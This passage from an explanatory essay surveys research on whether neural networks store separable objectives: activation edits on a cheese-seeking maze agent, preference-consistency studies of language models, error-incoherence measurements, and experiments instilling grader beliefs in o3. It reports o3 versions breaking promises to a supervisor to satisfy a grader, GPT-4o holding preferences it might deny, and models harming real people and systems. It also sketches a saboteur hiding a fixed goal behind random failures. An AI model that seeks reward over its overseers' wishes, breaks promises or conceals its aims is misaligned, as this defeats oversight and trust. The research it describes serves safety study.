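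Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, which about halfway through the network form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, the high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To check that these grids affected behavior, they replaced the numbers in them with those the network produced for other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 grids therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

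The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, setting it to a high value in one of the 11 grids. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and the effect weakened as the chosen square got farther from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they averaged the probabilities that the agent would make each move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent has less than a 3% chance of walking ten steps without a wrong move, although it can stray and come back. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers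 hadn't found.

These results show that you can redirect the agent, but they don't quite show that you can replace its objective. The edit changes where the network registers cheese, so the agent goes to a new place but is still looking for cheese. To replace the objective, you would have to make it seek something else.

Another experiment came closer to separating the objective from the rest of the network. The researchers took the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" as the agent ran, the agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. But this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may be another change to the network's map of the maze rather than to its objective. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose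 path reached higher up. Adding it drew the agent toward the top-right corner.

If the network stored the strength of each goal as a separate number, it should be possible to turn each one up or down. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. The two edits that did work also worked together, which surprised the researchers. They described the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Wentworth had hoped that goals would be retargetable, but the finding that they are redundant and distributed is closer to what Shah expected.

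### Does the cheese agent have a reward function?

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, went further in a forum discussion, arguing that the network does not internally represent a reward function and optimize it. The discussion was about a post that assumed a trained network picks up a goal at random from all those that fit its training.

Turner's first argument was that this assumption hardly predicts what the agent does. Training only put cheese in the top-right area, so it didn't determine what counts as a reward elsewhere. A function could match the training reward in that area and elsewhere reward only standing in the bottom-left square. Very few of the functions that fit the training would send the agent to cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Turner had predicted both behaviors before seeing any results, by supposing that a network develops motives related to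 whatever obviously accompanied reward in training.

That argument counts against a random choice of goal, but it doesn't rule out that the agent has one particular reward function, learned in a more predictable way. Turner's second argument was that the findings from inside the network were in tension with a stored reward function, though Turner called this tension "not total and undeniable". Turner offered to bet on the point.

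Someone replied that an agent's policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the agent computes that function, just as a physical object conserves momentum even if someone has stuck a label with the wrong momentum on it. The fact that several distances influence the agent therefore doesn't rule out such a function.

Turner's team had suggested a candidate objective. The agent might get more value the closer it is to the top-right corner, get a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, prefer rewards sooner, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that this would fit once somebody worked out the numbers. They weakly suspected that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a single maze, so that it might set off for one goal and then favor the other only because of its position.

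The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was whether a single function could describe the agent's behavior, which more data could settle. The other was whether the network stores such a function. Turner has the better case on the second question, because the only goal-related parts anyone found track where things are, not how much they are worth. But Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 grids by eye, looking for the position of the cheese, and could easily have missed an objective stored in a less visible form.

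### Consistent preferences in language models

Language models have far more possible goals than a maze agent does, so researchers have mostly started by studying the models' choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these events and asked which event they would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

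They then tried to summarize each model's answers by giving every event an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model prefers event A to event B is

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the scaled difference into a probability, which is 50% when the values are equal. If a model's answers had no order, no set of values would predict them well.

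The values predicted larger models' answers to questions not used in the fit more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair of three options would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. Larger models' values for uncertain events were also closer to the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes.

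Language models can have preferences that nobody designed. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. So asking a model about its values is a poor way to learn its objective, even when its choices are consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an event's value from the activations it produced inside the models. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the values fitted directly to the models' answers. This is weak evidence for a readable objective. A probe could succeed by picking up many separate features, such as whether an event harms people or involves money, and adding them together itself. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network also adds them up, or that it uses the total to choose.

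Researchers could test replacement by overwriting the value of one event in the activations and checking whether the model's choices changed to match. The researchers suggested such methods for future work. Instead, they retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that retraining can change a model's stated preferences and that the change carries over to questions not used in training. Since retraining can alter any part of the network, the result gives little evidence about where the preferences were.

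Stated preferences may also have limited influence on what a model does. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named the option they valued most only a little over 60% of the time. The Llama model did so 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterward.

### Are the mistakes of capable models random?

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do this by having them attempt the same tasks at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

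$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the right answer, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. If all your darts land three centimeters left of the target, your error is all bias. If half land three centimeters left and half land three centimeters right, your error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

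Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent it was, meaning that a larger share of its error came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

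Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more consistent, because a model can have stable preferences on average and still be unreliable when it works on something for a long time. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers to simple questions, which removes most of the variance, while Hägele and colleagues measured that variance on difficult tasks.

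We can't tell from either result whether a model stores an objective. The red-seeking lander has no stored objective, but it would make the same mistake every time, so its error would be all bias. A system with an objective can also produce errors that look random. Suppose a saboteur who wants a program to fail makes it fail one of its ten tests, chosen at random, on each attempt. The program then passes each test 90% of the time. By the method that Hägele and colleagues used for programming, the squared bias is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ and the variance is $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, so the error-incoherence is 90% even though the saboteur has a single fixed goal.

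Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they only measured tasks with a known right answer, and that finding hidden goals remains an important problem. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models get better at what they are trained to do.

In one of their experiments, they trained transformers of various sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This gives some support to the idea that a network can acquire a goal and the ability to pursue it at different rates. It doesn't show that the two are in different parts of the network, because the researchers inferred both from the paths the transformers took.

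### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

The o3 experiments of July 2026 came closer to testing replacement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's beliefs about what would satisfy its objective but left the objective alone. A model that is trying to do whatever its grader rewards should then act on the new beliefs.

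They instilled beliefs by training a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, so the model couldn't copy the behavior from them. According to Højmark and colleagues, Samuel Marks and others had used a similar method in 2025 to study hidden objectives, and the models acted on the beliefs they acquired.

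The design had to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code might use it because it assumes that users want it too. Each model therefore learned two opposite preferences at once. In one copy the grader preferred style $f$ and the users preferred the alternative, and in the other copy the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often the model uses style $f$, the measure is

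$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leaders in place of users, and with an invented European law as a control.

They applied this measure to four versions of o3 from a run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions shifted toward the grader. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the results changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

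The effect also extended to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were swapped. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

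The late version of the model behaves in opposite ways under two opposite beliefs, and "do what the grader rewards" describes its behavior in both cases. A fixed list of habits wouldn't predict this, because the same habits would have to produce opposite behavior. The late version seems instead to have a general aim and to work out the details from what it believes. This is the best behavioral evidence so far that training can give a language model something like a separable objective.

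But Højmark and colleagues didn't locate the aim, and their method can't show that the model stores it in one place. Many separate habits, each sensitive to what graders like, could produce the same result. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situations, so a model might seek reward in programming tasks and follow other habits in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking increased less on some of the programming tasks, perhaps because the models didn't recall the documents there. The evidence on how the tendency grows all comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not broadly check whether the added training had changed the models in other ways.

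Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which provide evidence from inside a model. Using probes, Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from other environments, and that the difference grew during training. When they steered the activations away from the model's representation of a grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

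That experiment both reads the model and intervenes on it, but it has the same ambiguity as the cheese experiments. The representation of a grader may only record that there is a grader, as the 11 grids recorded where the cheese was, and the aim of pleasing the grader could be elsewhere in the model. The fall in reward also doesn't show whether the steered model kept its skill, since it could have stopped trying to please the grader or become worse at the tasks. To find out, someone would have to judge its work by a standard other than the grader's.

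### Character training that stays in its place

Developers routinely try to change their models' values through training meant to give them a good character. If a model had one stored objective and this training changed it, the change should show up in every context. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

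This is what you would expect on the bundle of heuristics view, since training a rule for one situation needn't affect the rules for others. It also fits a model with a separable objective that the training never reached. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model that seeks reward might respond to character training by learning that graders reward kindness or honesty in those particular situations, without changing its underlying aim.

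Their method could help distinguish these explanations. Developers could take a model whose character training worked in one context and instill the belief that the grader there now rewards the old behavior, while the developers still want the new one. If the model returns to its old behavior, the training mostly taught it what would be rewarded. If it keeps the new behavior, the training changed something that doesn't depend on the grader, even if only in that context.

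Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. It did so partly because models have taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. To find out, researchers need to read only the aim that was active in that episode. They could do this even in a system with many aims, like Bob the prisoner, if they look while the dangerous aim is active.
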